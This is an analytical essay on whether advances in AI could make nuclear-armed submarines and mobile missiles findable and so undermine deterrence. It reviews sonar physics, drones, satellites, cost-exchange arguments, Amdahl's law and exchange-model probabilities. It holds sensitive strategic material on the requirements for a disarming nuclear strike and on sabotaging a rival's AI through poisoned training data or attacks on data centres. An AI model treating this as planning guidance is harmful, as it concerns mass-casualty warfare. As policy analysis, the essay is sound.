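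Stefanick's weakest step is to treat deception mainly as a defender's tool. Clark and Walton, in *Fighting into the Bastions* (2023), agree that long-range active sonar threatens American submarines that work alone. They propose that intruding submarines bring jammers and decoys of their own, and they think the Navy could field most of what it needs within five years. If they are right, a defender's sensor network would also have to deal with false alarms, and the contest between intruders and defenders would be closer than Stefanick suggests.

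### What a bastion costs

Protecting a bastion takes ships, aircraft and attack submarines that could be used elsewhere. A Chinese attack submarine guarding missile submarines in the Yellow Sea is not threatening American aircraft carriers in the Philippine Sea. Russia gives up flexibility in the same way. Air defences add little to this burden, since both countries need them near their coasts anyway. The United States largely avoids the burden because its missile submarines don't need guards, which is a very large advantage for a navy with commitments all over the world. Stefanick expects China and Russia to look for cheaper protection in mines, seabed sensors and drones.

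Hunting missile submarines would also tie up much of the attacker's own submarine fleet. In 1985 the United States had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific, but by late 2022 it had 50 in all. In Stefanick's example, ten would go to China's bastions and ten to Russia's, which is 40 per cent of the fleet and a larger share of the boats not under repair. In a war over Taiwan, the Navy would want the same submarines to sink Chinese ships, protect carriers and supply ships, and watch the coasts of Russia and North Korea.

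The safety of China's missile submarines therefore depends partly on American choices. Stefanick calls it "somewhat conditional" on how the United States uses its attack submarines. A president who cared more about disarming China than about winning the conventional war could commit far more than ten attack submarines to the search.

### Physical limits on underwater networks

Drones might relieve this shortage if navies could build enough of them and connect them. In *Testimony Prepared for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2026), Horowitz said that China's investment in drones could transform the naval balance in the Indo-Pacific. In Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026), however, Bruce Jones and David Victor accept that the AI revolution is real but conclude that the laws of physics, "for now", keep the seas far from transparent. According to a summary of their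 argument in the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026), AI on land can join many devices into a "kill web", which passes targets from sensors to weapons. Underwater physics sharply limits such webs, so Jones and Victor expect stealth to matter more than connectivity.

The main obstacle is communication, because underwater devices have to rely mostly on sound, which is slow and carries little data. At about 1.5 kilometres a second, a message takes more than a minute to travel 100 kilometres, and anyone in between may hear it. In *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026), Jones made a similar point and added that crossing the Atlantic or Pacific uses up a drone's energy and computing power. He also said that the United States had no major operational programme for large underwater drones, though that could change quickly.

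Stefanick's figures suggest that trailing missile submarines with drones would take a very large number of drones. A Chinese study calculated that a large drone with an advanced hydrogen power system could travel about 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, or roughly 12 days, while a missile submarine can stay at sea for months. Drones would therefore have to trail it in relays. Nobody knows in advance where the submarine will go, so a replacement must be waiting within signalling range wherever a drone runs low on power. If drones can signal each other over 10 kilometres, covering ten million square kilometres would take about 100,000 of them, not counting those in transit or under repair.

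That number falls with the square of the signalling range. At 50 kilometres, it would be 4,000, which a rich country might be able to afford. But Stefanick thinks even a 10-kilometre signal would probably be loud enough for the submarine to hear. A pack of drones that travelled with the submarine would not need a grid, but their batteries would all run down at the same time. The estimate is a good argument against this design, but it does not rule out others. A small nuclear reactor would solve the energy problem, though Stefanick expects a reactor-powered drone quiet enough to be useful to cost nearly as much as a crewed submarine.

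### Technologies that help both sides

Stefanick deals only with submarines. Fetter and Sankaran also consider mobile missiles, and they are less confident that these forces will stay hard to find. They expect cheap satellites to strengthen the ability to retaliate in some ways and weaken it in others.

Large networks of small satellites would help nuclear forces mostly by improving communications and warning. A hidden launcher is useless if it never receives the order to fire, and today both orders and warnings of an attack pass through a small number of large satellites that an enemy could destroy. A network of 30,000 small satellites would put about two dozen high above the horizon at any point on earth. SpaceX can already add 60 to an orbit with a single rocket, so satellites that an attacker shot down could be steadily replaced. Small satellites could also carry heat sensors to detect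 missile launches, which would make it harder to disable a country's warning system before striking it.

Fetter and Sankaran do not consider satellites that take ordinary photographs a serious threat to these forces. The satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies, which on average they get about 30 per cent of the time over land. Fetter and Sankaran checked the 2021 weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that all four were visible at the same time for only 64 of the year's 8,760 hours.

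Radar satellites do not have these limits, and small ones have become much cheaper. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office studied military radar satellites that would have cost about $1 billion for each additional satellite. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million. Each covers only about a hundredth of the area that one of the larger satellites would have covered, so the price of coverage has fallen far less than the price of a satellite. Still, a country can buy small satellites gradually, and a large number of them can revisit the same place more often. Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds or thousands could monitor the earth's surface persistently.

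The best argument for this view, in the case of mobile missiles, is that they can be disguised. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a long-range missile that would travel in a vehicle that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry and weighed about the same. An analyst with even the sharpest satellite picture could not have picked it out from hundreds of thousands of other lorries. But if a disguised launcher travels in a convoy, as the SS-25 did, the other vehicles may give it away.

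Fetter and Sankaran also note that a country may never use all its countermeasures in peacetime exercises. An attacker would then be relying on recognition software that had never been exposed to them, and the days before a nuclear war would leave little time to adapt it. This should worry a careful attacker even if the software has done well in every test. However, satellites that cannot follow launchers in the field may still detect crews preparing to leave their bases. An enemy who believed war was coming might be tempted to strike before the launchers left.

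### What governments believe, and why

Western governments have shown their confidence in submarines mainly by paying for them. The US Navy's next missile submarine, the Columbia class, has been its top shipbuilding priority since 2013. Britain relies on submarines to carry all of its nuclear weapons, and France relies on them to carry most of its own. These commitments are sincere, but they also give officials a reason to defend the choice of submarines. A navy that doubted its missile submarines would endanger its most important programme, and a British minister who did so in public would cast doubt on the country's whole deterrent.

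American officers speak more freely about rivals' submarines. In 2021 General Glen VanHerck, who was responsible for defending North America, told Congress that Russia's newest cruise-missile submarines were "very quiet" and nearly on a par with American ones. Stefanick infers that Russia's newest missile submarines, the Borei class, may be nearly as quiet, because US naval intelligence had rated them only slightly noisier than the cruise-missile submarines. In 2022 Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that Chinese missile submarines could patrol continuously from a protected bastion in the South China Sea.

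Commanders who ask Congress for money have an incentive to describe rivals as formidable. James Fanell, a retired naval intelligence officer, testified in 2018 that Chinese boats were "not so loud" that the Navy could be sure of finding them once a crisis began. He therefore argued that American submarines should follow every Chinese missile boat from the moment it left port. His testimony supports Stefanick's view that submarines are hard to find if the search starts late, but an attacker could avoid that search by following them from port as Fanell proposed.

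### The assumptions behind the confidence

Stefanick's forecast relies on change being gradual enough for defenders to respond. He argues that any system able to watch whole oceans would need large numbers of satellites or other active sensors, so rivals would see it coming and prepare jammers and decoys well in advance. This is convincing for hardware on that scale, but much less so for better software running on microphones already on the seabed, because rivals could not see the upgrade. For that case, he has to rely on the physical limits of sonar. Sanchez agrees with him about the near term, finding no meaningful threat to submarine forces that are survivable today.

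It is harder to be confident about the more distant future. The Hoover Institution, in a chapter on undersea warfare, expects the contest between submarines and their hunters to continue for decades but calls the long-term outlook "highly uncertain", particularly in the late 2030s and 2040s. Stefanick himself urges the United States to keep studying ocean physics in case it has missed a combination of effects and sensors. The Pentagon cleared his text for release in February 2024, and its section on AI covers neural networks that classify signals or generate fake ones. His 20-year forecast does not account for the possibility that AI could speed up the search for new physical effects.

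Stefanick also assumes that defenders are alert. His example begins with five of about ten Russian boats and five of about eight Chinese ones already at sea. He accepts that satellites can find submarines in port or on the surface, and assumes that each navy has some procedure for getting them safely to deep water, though he admits that the details are largely speculation. A surprise attack could destroy the boats in port, and hunters that had picked up the others as they left would not need to search at random. He concedes that trailing submarines from peacetime is the attacker's most plausible option, but answers that defenders can concentrate sensors at the harbour approaches and clear away any submarines trailing each boat on its way out. That may well work, but it depends on the competence of particular navies rather than on the physics of the ocean.

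Finally, all outsiders must judge classified systems from public evidence. Stefanick takes his detection ranges from a Chinese academic paper, and some of his evidence on Chinese noise levels dates from 2009. His long career gives him better judgement than most, but he could not have published a secret breakthrough if he knew of one. The Pentagon's clearance to publish does not mean that it vouches for his accuracy. He argues that the central difficulties do not depend on secrets, because every detector must trade missed targets against false alarms, and sound fades and scatters in the sea. Those limits are real, but outsiders do not know how close the best secret systems have come to them. Civilian experts in the Cold War knew the same physics and still did not know how often American submarines were following Soviet ones.

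## The view that a large lead in AI could overturn nuclear deterrence

Stefanick's forecast assumes that rivals will have time to counter each new sensor. A newer argument drops that assumption. Its proponents mostly accept that submarines and mobile launchers are hard to find with today's equipment, but they expect AI to take over much of the research and engineering behind military hardware. They therefore think a country far enough ahead in AI could field detection systems and missile defences faster, or more cheaply, than its rival could respond.

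In an early version of this view, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI, claimed that superintelligent systems would find an adversary's nuclear weapons and disable them with billions of tiny drones. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) thought he could be right but were not persuaded, because nuclear weapons are fairly primitive machines that hackers cannot reach directly, and physics limits how much usable engine noise gets through churning seawater. They also complained that, in discussions of AI, people too often imagine systems that can do anything.

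### Six requirements for a disarming strike

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026) assumes much less. Govind Pimpale is a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who used to test AI systems. He had already worked through the engineering in a longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* The AI he imagines for the mid-2030s does most programming and routine office work, quickly and around the clock, but need not be superintelligent. He thinks only the United States and China could use it to attempt a disarming strike. He treats Russia mainly as a target, because it has no significant AI industry and would have to rely on freely available models several years behind the best.

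Pimpale lists six things an attacker would have to achieve together:

1. Prevent launch on warning, with fast-arriving weapons or by disabling the warning system.
2. Locate the missile submarines and destroy them all within minutes.
3. Locate and destroy the mobile launchers.
4. Destroy every silo.
5. Shoot down the missiles that survive.
6. Overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

In his view, cost has protected deterrence so far, and none of the six is physically impossible. He expects AI to help most with submarines, missile defence and the taboo. Radar and laser satellites would find the submarines, and underwater drones would follow them. Missile defence matters most to the plan, because an attacker who could stop a few dozen missiles would not need to find every submarine.

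Pimpale applies Lieber and Press's point about accuracy to the taboo on using nuclear weapons. He calculates that if warheads landed within 10 to 15 metres of a silo, a yield of 0.3 kilotons would be enough to destroy it, and a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. That estimate is probably too low for a whole campaign, because it describes attacks on silos, which are mostly far from cities, and bomber bases are generally closer. A 1986 simulation that he cites put the immediate deaths from attacks on American bomber bases at 4.2 to 6.7 million, though with far larger warheads.

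Surprise would make the attacker's task much easier. Pimpale writes that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime, so only a few submarines at sea would be in unknown locations. But he admits that preparing the strike would take months and involve several branches of the armed forces. One leak could lead the victim to disperse its launchers and send more submarines to sea.

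### The cost-exchange ratio

Pimpale's economic argument uses the cost-exchange ratio, a measure from Cold War debates over missile defence that compares the cost of adding a weapon with the cost of countering it. In his example, a country can build one more nuclear missile for $1 million, and its rival needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it. The rival must spend ten times as much to keep up, so missile defence is a losing strategy.

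If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, stopping a dollar's worth of missiles costs ten cents. A country planning a first strike can then afford a shield against the missiles its strike misses. The victim can add silos, submarines and launchers, but each addition costs more than the attacker spends to neutralise it. Earlier arms races ended partly because both sides found them equally ruinous, but this one would hurt the country with weaker AI much more.

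The ratio reverses only if the leader's costs fall and the rival's do not. Pimpale expects this even without better robots, because much of the price of military hardware pays for mental work such as design, systems integration, testing plans, contracts and paperwork. Defence work is especially expensive because the staff need security clearances, whereas an AI system would need to be cleared only once.

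His evidence comes partly from the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, and another 21 to 22 per cent on sales, legal work and administration. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on production and launches, which involve office work, welding, assembly and bought-in parts.

These figures support a smaller saving than Pimpale needs. If AI did all the research and administration at no cost but production costs stayed the same, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. He forecasts a factor of ten, which would also require production costs to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. His example goes further and makes the interceptor a hundred times cheaper, whereas a tenfold cut would bring its cost to $1 million, the same as the missile.

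Pimpale partly answers this by arguing that bought-in parts also contain a lot of intellectual labour. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference comes from research and qualification testing, whose cost the maker can spread over only a few sales. Automation at the suppliers could therefore make parts cheaper as well, but somebody would still have to test real hardware. Research would also be a smaller share of total costs for a country building tens of thousands of interceptors than for a small launch company, so automating it would save proportionately less.

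### Undersea research at ten times the speed

Pimpale mainly expects existing technologies to become cheap, but *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), raises the possibility of new ones. It asks readers to imagine that by 2030 AI has made undersea sensing advance ten times faster. The next ten years would then bring a century of advances at the old rate, so the science of 2040 would be what planners had expected in 2130. The last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment, and the science of detection would already be fifty years beyond what planners had expected for the end of its working life.

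Pruet and colleagues use this example to show that governments have no experience of planning for such a pace. They do not predict that it will happen, and they avoid forecasting dates or what AI will eventually be able to do, but they call it "not purely speculative". Researchers have long tried to use AI to pick a submarine's magnetic signal out of the noise and to combine data from different kinds of sensor. AI is also starting to show promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Superconducting instruments are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance from a metal hull, and would be easier to use in the field if they needed less cooling. Pruet and colleagues report no confirmed breakthrough.

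Pruet and colleagues argue that the case that AI will substantially advance science gets stronger every day, but that there are "very few measurements of its impact" and no sound way to predict its future impact. Microsoft's chief executive wants to compress 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that AI could even slow science down, by making flawed theories useful enough that researchers keep them for longer. Pruet and colleagues call for large studies to settle the question, and warn that assuming little will change only seems cautious.

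The thought experiment leaves out that faster research could also help countries hide their forces. Even a century of research does not guarantee a way to detect submarines at long range, because they may have no signature, however faint, that an instrument could pick up from that distance. Faster research would show sooner whether such a signature exists.

### Why a lead might not be enough

Winter-Levy and Lalwani answered much of this argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours in March 2026, three months before Pimpale's article. They start from the need to find every weapon at once. Pimpale's missile shield is meant to relax that requirement, but Winter-Levy points out that a shield would take years to build and that rivals would see it being built.

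They also object that nobody can rehearse the strike. A navy cannot practise sinking all of a rival's submarines, and it cannot test malicious software on the rival's real command network because the test might look like the start of an attack. It would have to use a model of the network, which would be only as good as the navy's knowledge of a very secret system. This objection is strong for the strike but weaker for the search, because a navy can test a detection system on its own submarines and can follow foreign ones in peacetime, as the United States did in the Cold War.

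A country does not need advanced AI to drive its launchers faster, hang netting over roads or build decoys, so a rival that is years behind in AI may be only slightly behind in its ability to hide. Pimpale concedes much of this for mobile launchers. He thinks a defender could cover patrol routes with radar-blocking metal mesh and deploy decoys within months, but that the attacker would then look for other signs, such as exhaust fumes drifting out of the covered roads, and that each further round would cost the defender more. He may be right about the later rounds, but in the first the defender would spend far less than the attacker, since metal mesh is cheaper than a fleet of satellites.

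Finally, a leader would have to trust the system. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. To believe it, the president would also have to be certain that the system had overcome every Chinese countermeasure. Even then, acting on this would mean launching hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy adds that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons. American leaders at the time doubted that the public would accept a preventive nuclear war, and they did not want to be the aggressor.

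Pimpale thinks a country might benefit from such a capability without using it, because a rival that saw no chance of surviving a nuclear war might give in. That is plausible, but the rival, too, would have to believe in an untested system. Proving that the system works, for example by announcing where the rival's submarines are, would also give the rival a reason to change how it hides them.

### What they concede about fast progress

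Winter-Levy and Lalwani do not claim that these obstacles would always hold. In Winter-Levy's account, a window of vulnerability opens if AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states adapt. That could happen because AI leaps ahead within weeks or months, or simply because a government is slow to react.

He thinks larger windows could open if a country suddenly became much better at interpreting signals and images it already collects. Rivals might not notice the change, and that possibility is also the weak point in Stefanick's forecast.

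Winter-Levy expects armed forces to need time even after a sudden breakthrough to test the system, rewrite their plans and change their organisations, but calls the length of this delay unknowable. The former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig similarly says, in his interview with Pruet and colleagues, that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. He compares the problem to serving a feast to someone whose jaw is wired shut. Lalwani says a very fast AI take-off "could really change the calculus" on deterrence, and wants governments to prepare for one even if they think it unlikely.

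### Evidence that AI is speeding up research

AI is improving very quickly. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, driven by models that reason through a problem before answering. In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's internal record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, considers this measure key to understanding progress in AI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a post for the evaluation group METR, plotted the 13 models in the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

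AI did not necessarily cause the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training. Once it solved the problem, two years of human research took effect at once, and the company had spare computing power to apply it. gw does not insist on this explanation but thinks others should have to improve on it. That seems fair, since the curve covers only one company and bends at about the time OpenAI released the product of that research. AI's contribution may grow soon. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Pachocki thinks AI could help discover a burst of new training methods as early as 2027.

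The loss also doesn't measure everything models can do. Kaplan (2026) published a falling curve for Anthropic's models too, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He stresses that the measure doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. Lorica gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

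More direct evidence comes from people who use AI at work. METR (2026) reported in February that recent models materially speed up software developers, whereas early-2025 models had slowed experienced ones. In July, METR cited two estimates of how much AI multiplies researchers' productivity: about twofold, from its own survey work, and about fourfold, from Anthropic. Both rely on researchers' own reports and came with strong warnings. Anthropic says its staff merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding tools alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. The gain is well below eightfold because writing code is only part of research.

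AI is already speeding up some research, probably by a factor of two or more in software, but nobody has shown a comparable gain in undersea sensing. Pruet and colleagues observe that AI has advanced fastest on problems with clear right and wrong answers, such as those in mathematics. A computer can check a proof or run code immediately, but a physicist with a new idea for detecting submarines has to take an instrument to sea to test it, and may need recordings that another navy keeps secret.

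### From an invention to a working system

If AI speeds up only the research and design of a detection system, the whole project speeds up by a smaller factor. Suppose the system takes ten years to field, with five years for research and design and five for building, testing and deployment. If AI makes research and design ten times faster, that stage takes six months and the whole project takes five and a half years, which is about 1.8 times faster. Even instant research and design would only double the project's speed.

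Engineers call this rule Amdahl's law. If a share f of the work stays at its old speed and the rest goes s times faster, the whole job goes 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s) times faster. The table applies the rule to the ten-year project, using an even split between the two halves as an illustration.

| Speed-up of research and design | Speed-up of building, testing and deployment | Time to field the system | Overall speed-up |
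|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | none | 7.5 years | 1.3 times |
| 4 times | none | 6.25 years | 1.6 times |
| 10 times | none | 5.5 years | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 2 times | 3 years | 3.3 times |
| 10 times | 10 times | 1 year | 10 times |

If AI made research ten times faster, research would take six months, but production would still take five years. Doubling the speed of production would then save two and a half years, while speeding up research further could save six months at most. If AI also made production ten times faster, a country could field the whole system in a year. Few governments could notice such a project, agree on a response and fund it in that time unless their own factories had also sped up.

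Pimpale himself cites Amdahl's law and calls production the biggest uncertainty in his assessment of submarine detection. Much manufacturing knowledge lies in workers' habits and has never been written down, so there is little to train an AI system on. Even with heavy use of AI, he expects new satellites to take at least a year or two, a full submarine-tracking system two to four years, and missile defences three to five. These are one analyst's judgements about programmes that nobody has attempted on this scale.

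The share of physical work varies between systems. If it is a tenth of the job, as it might be for new software running on microphones already in place, doing the rest ten times faster makes the whole job about five times faster. If it is four-fifths, as it might be for a large fleet of satellites or drones, the whole job gets only about 1.2 times faster. The improvements that AI could deliver fastest are therefore also the ones that rivals are least likely to see, but the physics of sonar would still limit such software.

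### How long the lead would have to last

Whether a window opens also depends on which countermeasures the rival needs. Suppose the leader takes three years to field its system and the rival notices after one. If the rival's only effective countermeasure is a new class of submarine, which Pimpale thinks would take five to seven years to build even with very advanced AI, its existing boats are exposed for three to five years. If jammers, decoys or new patrol routes would be enough and take a year to arrange, the rival is ready a year before the leader fields its system. Pimpale's forecast of a window therefore depends on these quicker measures failing.

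The view also depends on a longer lead than any country has now. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months. With a lead that short, China would have equally good AI well before the United States finished a surveillance system that took two to four years to build. He expects the gap to widen once governments treat AI research as a military secret and the leader's AI helps to build its successors. The recent acceleration might support his argument. If a model's loss falls seven times faster, seven months bring roughly as much improvement as four years did before. A short lead could then mean a large difference in ability, though the leader's factories would not work any faster.

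The rival could also try to close the gap in AI itself. Pimpale suggests measures such as cutting off the leader's supply of chips or corrupting its training data, with attacks on data centres as a last resort because they would probably start a war. Another possibility is a treaty limiting satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, but he sees little reason for the leader to sign one while its position is improving. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang see mutual sabotage, which they call "mutually-assured AI malfunction", as the only way for great powers to avoid dangerous instability. Pimpale thinks sabotage would work only if the rival acted early. Running a trained model takes far less computing power than training one, so destroying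 data centres later would hold back the leader's next models but leave it able to run the ones it already had.

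## How analysts calculate survivability, and what they assume

A window of vulnerability is dangerous only if an attack would leave the victim with too little to retaliate. Nobody can observe that in advance, so analysts estimate it with a nuclear exchange model, which multiplies a few probabilities. Small changes in the assumptions can make the same force look safe or nearly worthless.

### From a force to the warheads that arrive

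An analyst starts with the weapons a country has deployed and counts those on alert, meaning at sea or dispersed in the field with their warheads fitted. The attacker already knows where the others are. The attacker must find a weapon on alert before destroying it, so if the chance of finding it is f, and the chance of destroying it once found is k, its chance of surviving is 1 − fk. The crew of a surviving weapon must then receive an order to fire, the missile must work, and its warhead must get past any missile defences.

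The table applies these steps to an invented force of 50 mobile launchers, each with one warhead. The attacker destroys 95 per cent of the launchers still in their garrisons. It finds 60 per cent of those in the field and destroys 80 per cent of the ones it finds, so 52 per cent of the launchers in the field survive. Orders reach 80 per cent of the survivors, 90 per cent of the missiles work, and interceptors stop half of the warheads.

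| | All 50 in garrison | 20 in the field | All 50 in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers that survive | 2.5 | 11.9 | 26 |
| Launchers that receive orders | 2.0 | 9.5 | 20.8 |
| Missiles that work | 1.8 | 8.6 | 18.7 |
| Warheads that arrive | 0.9 | 4.3 | 9.4 |
| Chance that no warhead arrives | 40% | 1% | 0.003% |

The attacker has the same sensors and weapons in every column. If the defender moves 20 launchers out of their garrisons, the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation falls from 40 per cent to 1 per cent.

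The bottom row matters most to a government considering a disarming strike, and the averages above it can be misleading. In the first column, fewer than one warhead arrives on average, but there is a 60 per cent chance that at least one does.

The chance of destroying a weapon once it is found depends partly on what the attacker is willing to use. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (Lieber and Press, 2016) compares the largest American conventional bombs, which explode with the force of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, with the smallest American nuclear weapon, at about 300 tons. A conventional bomb has to hit a hardened target directly, and jamming or bad weather can spoil its aim. Yet Ludvik found that governments that considered preventive strikes in past crises strongly preferred conventional weapons. An analyst who assumes a nuclear attack may therefore overestimate the chance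 of success, because the attacker's leaders might be unwilling to use nuclear weapons.

### Independent and shared failure

Suppose an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of five missile submarines. If the outcomes are independent, meaning that whether one boat is destroyed does not affect the odds for the others, the chance of destroying all five is 0.9 to the power of five, or 59 per cent. For 50 mobile launchers at 95 per cent each, it is only 8 per cent, which is why large numbers of hidden weapons have seemed so safe. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 50, the attacker would need a 99.8 per cent chance of destroying each one.

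Now suppose that the attacker relies on one new detection method, which has a 90 per cent chance of exposing every submarine and otherwise exposes none. Each submarine still has a 10 per cent chance of surviving, and half a submarine still survives on average, but the chance of destroying all five is now 90 per cent. The "partly shared" column in the table assumes a 50 per cent chance that one cause decides every outcome and a 50 per cent chance that the outcomes are independent.

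| Force | Chance of destroying each weapon | All destroyed: independent | All destroyed: partly shared | All destroyed: fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 submarines | 90% | 59% | 75% | 90% |
| 50 launchers | 95% | 8% | 51% | 95% |

Real cases would fall between the extremes. If the method has a 92 per cent chance of working and, when it works, the attacker has a 98 per cent chance of destroying each submarine, the attacker has an 83 per cent chance of destroying all five.

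Adding submarines protects a fleet less when the submarines are likely to survive or be lost together. Doubling the fleet from five to ten cuts the attacker's chance of total success from 59 to 35 per cent if the outcomes are independent, but leaves it at 90 per cent if every submarine shares the same outcome.

The assumption that submarines are detected independently of one another matters more for AI than any other. When an American crew trailed a Soviet submarine in the Cold War, much depended on the crew's skill, the local water and luck, and one crew losing its target did not make another crew lose theirs. But a navy can copy a trained classifier to every sensor it owns. If the program has learned to recognise a sound that all boats of one class make, the whole class is exposed at once. A newly discovered physical signature would have the same effect. Even in Stefanick's model, where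 ten attack submarines search separately for five boats, all ten have the same 10-kilometre detection range. If better software doubled that range, their chance of having found all five boats would reach 77 per cent in 90 days instead of 180.

An attack can also fail against every submarine at once. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, point out that widely used deep neural networks share a weakness to inputs designed to fool them, and that an opponent can corrupt their training data. A defender that found such a flaw in a submarine classifier could hide its whole fleet. The chance that all five submarines survive is 10 per cent in the fully shared case and one in 100,000 in the independent case.

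Testing can reduce an attacker's doubt about whether a detection method used against all the submarines works, but it cannot remove the chance involved in each search. Suppose a navy thinks its new detector has a 50 per cent chance of working. If the detector works, it finds a given submarine 98 per cent of the time, and if not, 10 per cent. After it succeeds in all three peacetime trials against foreign submarines, the navy should be more than 99 per cent sure that it works. However, the trials would not cover any countermeasures that the defender was saving for a war.

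Press recommends a mix of weapon types, which guards against all weapons of one type failing together. The mix would help less if general AI sped up research on every kind of detection at once.

### The 2006 model of an attack on Russia

Lieber and Press (2006), in *The End of MAD?*, published eleven years before their article on sensors, used an exchange model to argue that the United States was close to "nuclear primacy", the ability to disarm any other nuclear power with a first strike. They modelled a surprise American attack on Russia, which had the next largest arsenal and which they later called the hardest case for their claim. The attack used 2,890 nuclear weapons against 799 targets, or about 3.6 per target. *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), on the research website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, noted that they meant the attack could destroy every Russian strategic launcher.

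Most of the dispute was about the starting conditions. James Wirtz of the Naval Postgraduate School listed them in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), an exchange of letters about the article. In the model, Russia's submarines were in port, its bombers were on a few runways and its mobile missiles were in their garrisons. The United States had readied its whole force without Russia noticing, and Russia could not launch before the first warheads landed. Wirtz argued that these assumptions determined the result. If Russia had the same advantages, he wrote, only the American submarines at sea would survive, and the model would show Russian primacy.

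Lieber and Press replied that none of their critics had challenged the finding that the United States could carry out a disarming strike. Their reply was fair about the arithmetic, but Wirtz had challenged the conditions under which the finding applied. Lieber and Press had written that an attack on an alerted Russian arsenal "would still likely fail", so changing the alert level alone was enough to reverse the result.

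Russian reactions were harsher. Safranchuk (2006), in *Beyond MAD*, reports that critics across Russia considered the conclusion illogical and the method questionable. *Open to question* (2006), also from Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, objected to how Lieber and Press treated mobile missiles. They expected Russia to have as few as 150 land-based missiles by 2010, but about half of those would probably be on mobile launchers. They had dismissed the mobile launchers because they "rarely patrol", although outsiders knew very little about how often they patrolled. Even a few patrols would matter. If seven launchers were in the field and the attacker had an even chance of finding and destroying each one, it would destroy all seven less than 1 per cent of the time.

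Wirtz also argued that the attack would use up nearly all of the United States' strategic weapons and might leave it weaker for a while than Britain, France or China. A model with only two countries cannot account for that disadvantage.

The 2006 model shows what accurate missiles could do to a force that had not dispersed. It is little help in judging whether AI can find hidden weapons, because in Wirtz's account the attacker had almost nothing to find. Better detection would matter most against an alerted force, the case in which Lieber and Press expected the attack to fail.

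### Estimates for China

China's arsenal was long a much easier target than Russia's. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu Riqiang (2020) used a simplified exchange model to analyze a Soviet attack on China in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010. He found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in all three cases, and that this has remained true since. Wu concludes that China needs very little assurance to consider its deterrent effective, though many Western strategists would expect a country in that position to feel insecure.

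In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, he writes that China relies on "first strike uncertainty", which means preventing an enemy from being confident that a disarming strike would succeed completely, and that this uncertainty has to be high enough. *Merits of Uncertainty*, a Belfer Center notice for a seminar he gave on the model, links the result to Chinese leaders' decision to put political control of the weapons ahead of survivability and to their trust in the taboo against using them. The model's low scores therefore partly reflect a choice that China could reverse.

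Glaser and Fetter (2016) estimated what an American attack could do to China's 2015 nuclear force, which had about 45 missiles that could reach American cities, roughly 20 in silos and 25 on mobile launchers. Assuming that American intelligence had found every silo, they put the chance that no silo-based missile would survive at 55 to 95 per cent. If the outcomes were independent, that range implies a 97 to 99.7 per cent chance of destroying each silo, so a small change in the estimate for each silo greatly changes the overall result. If the United States could also detect failed missiles and quickly launch replacements, the chance of destroying all the silo-based missiles would be at least 90 per cent.

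The result for the mobile launchers depended on whether the attacker could detect them. If it could, and they stayed in place, as few as 25 nuclear weapons might destroy all 25 launchers. If they were moving along roads in predictable directions, the attack might take 100 to 300 weapons. Glaser and Fetter thought the launchers would probably be very survivable if China sent them into the field with their warheads early in a crisis, could fire from unprepared sites and took good care to avoid detection.

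China's submarines added little to its ability to retaliate in 2015, because a surviving weapon is useful only if it can reach its target. Glaser and Fetter calculated that a submarine leaving the naval base at Yulin would have to travel at least 5,300 kilometres before its missiles could reach Los Angeles. At a quiet speed that would take 11 to 15 days, during which American submarines could hunt it. Counting the submarine as a survivor on the day it left port would therefore have overstated China's ability to retaliate. The longer-range JL-3 missile may since have removed this problem.

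### Alert, warning and timing

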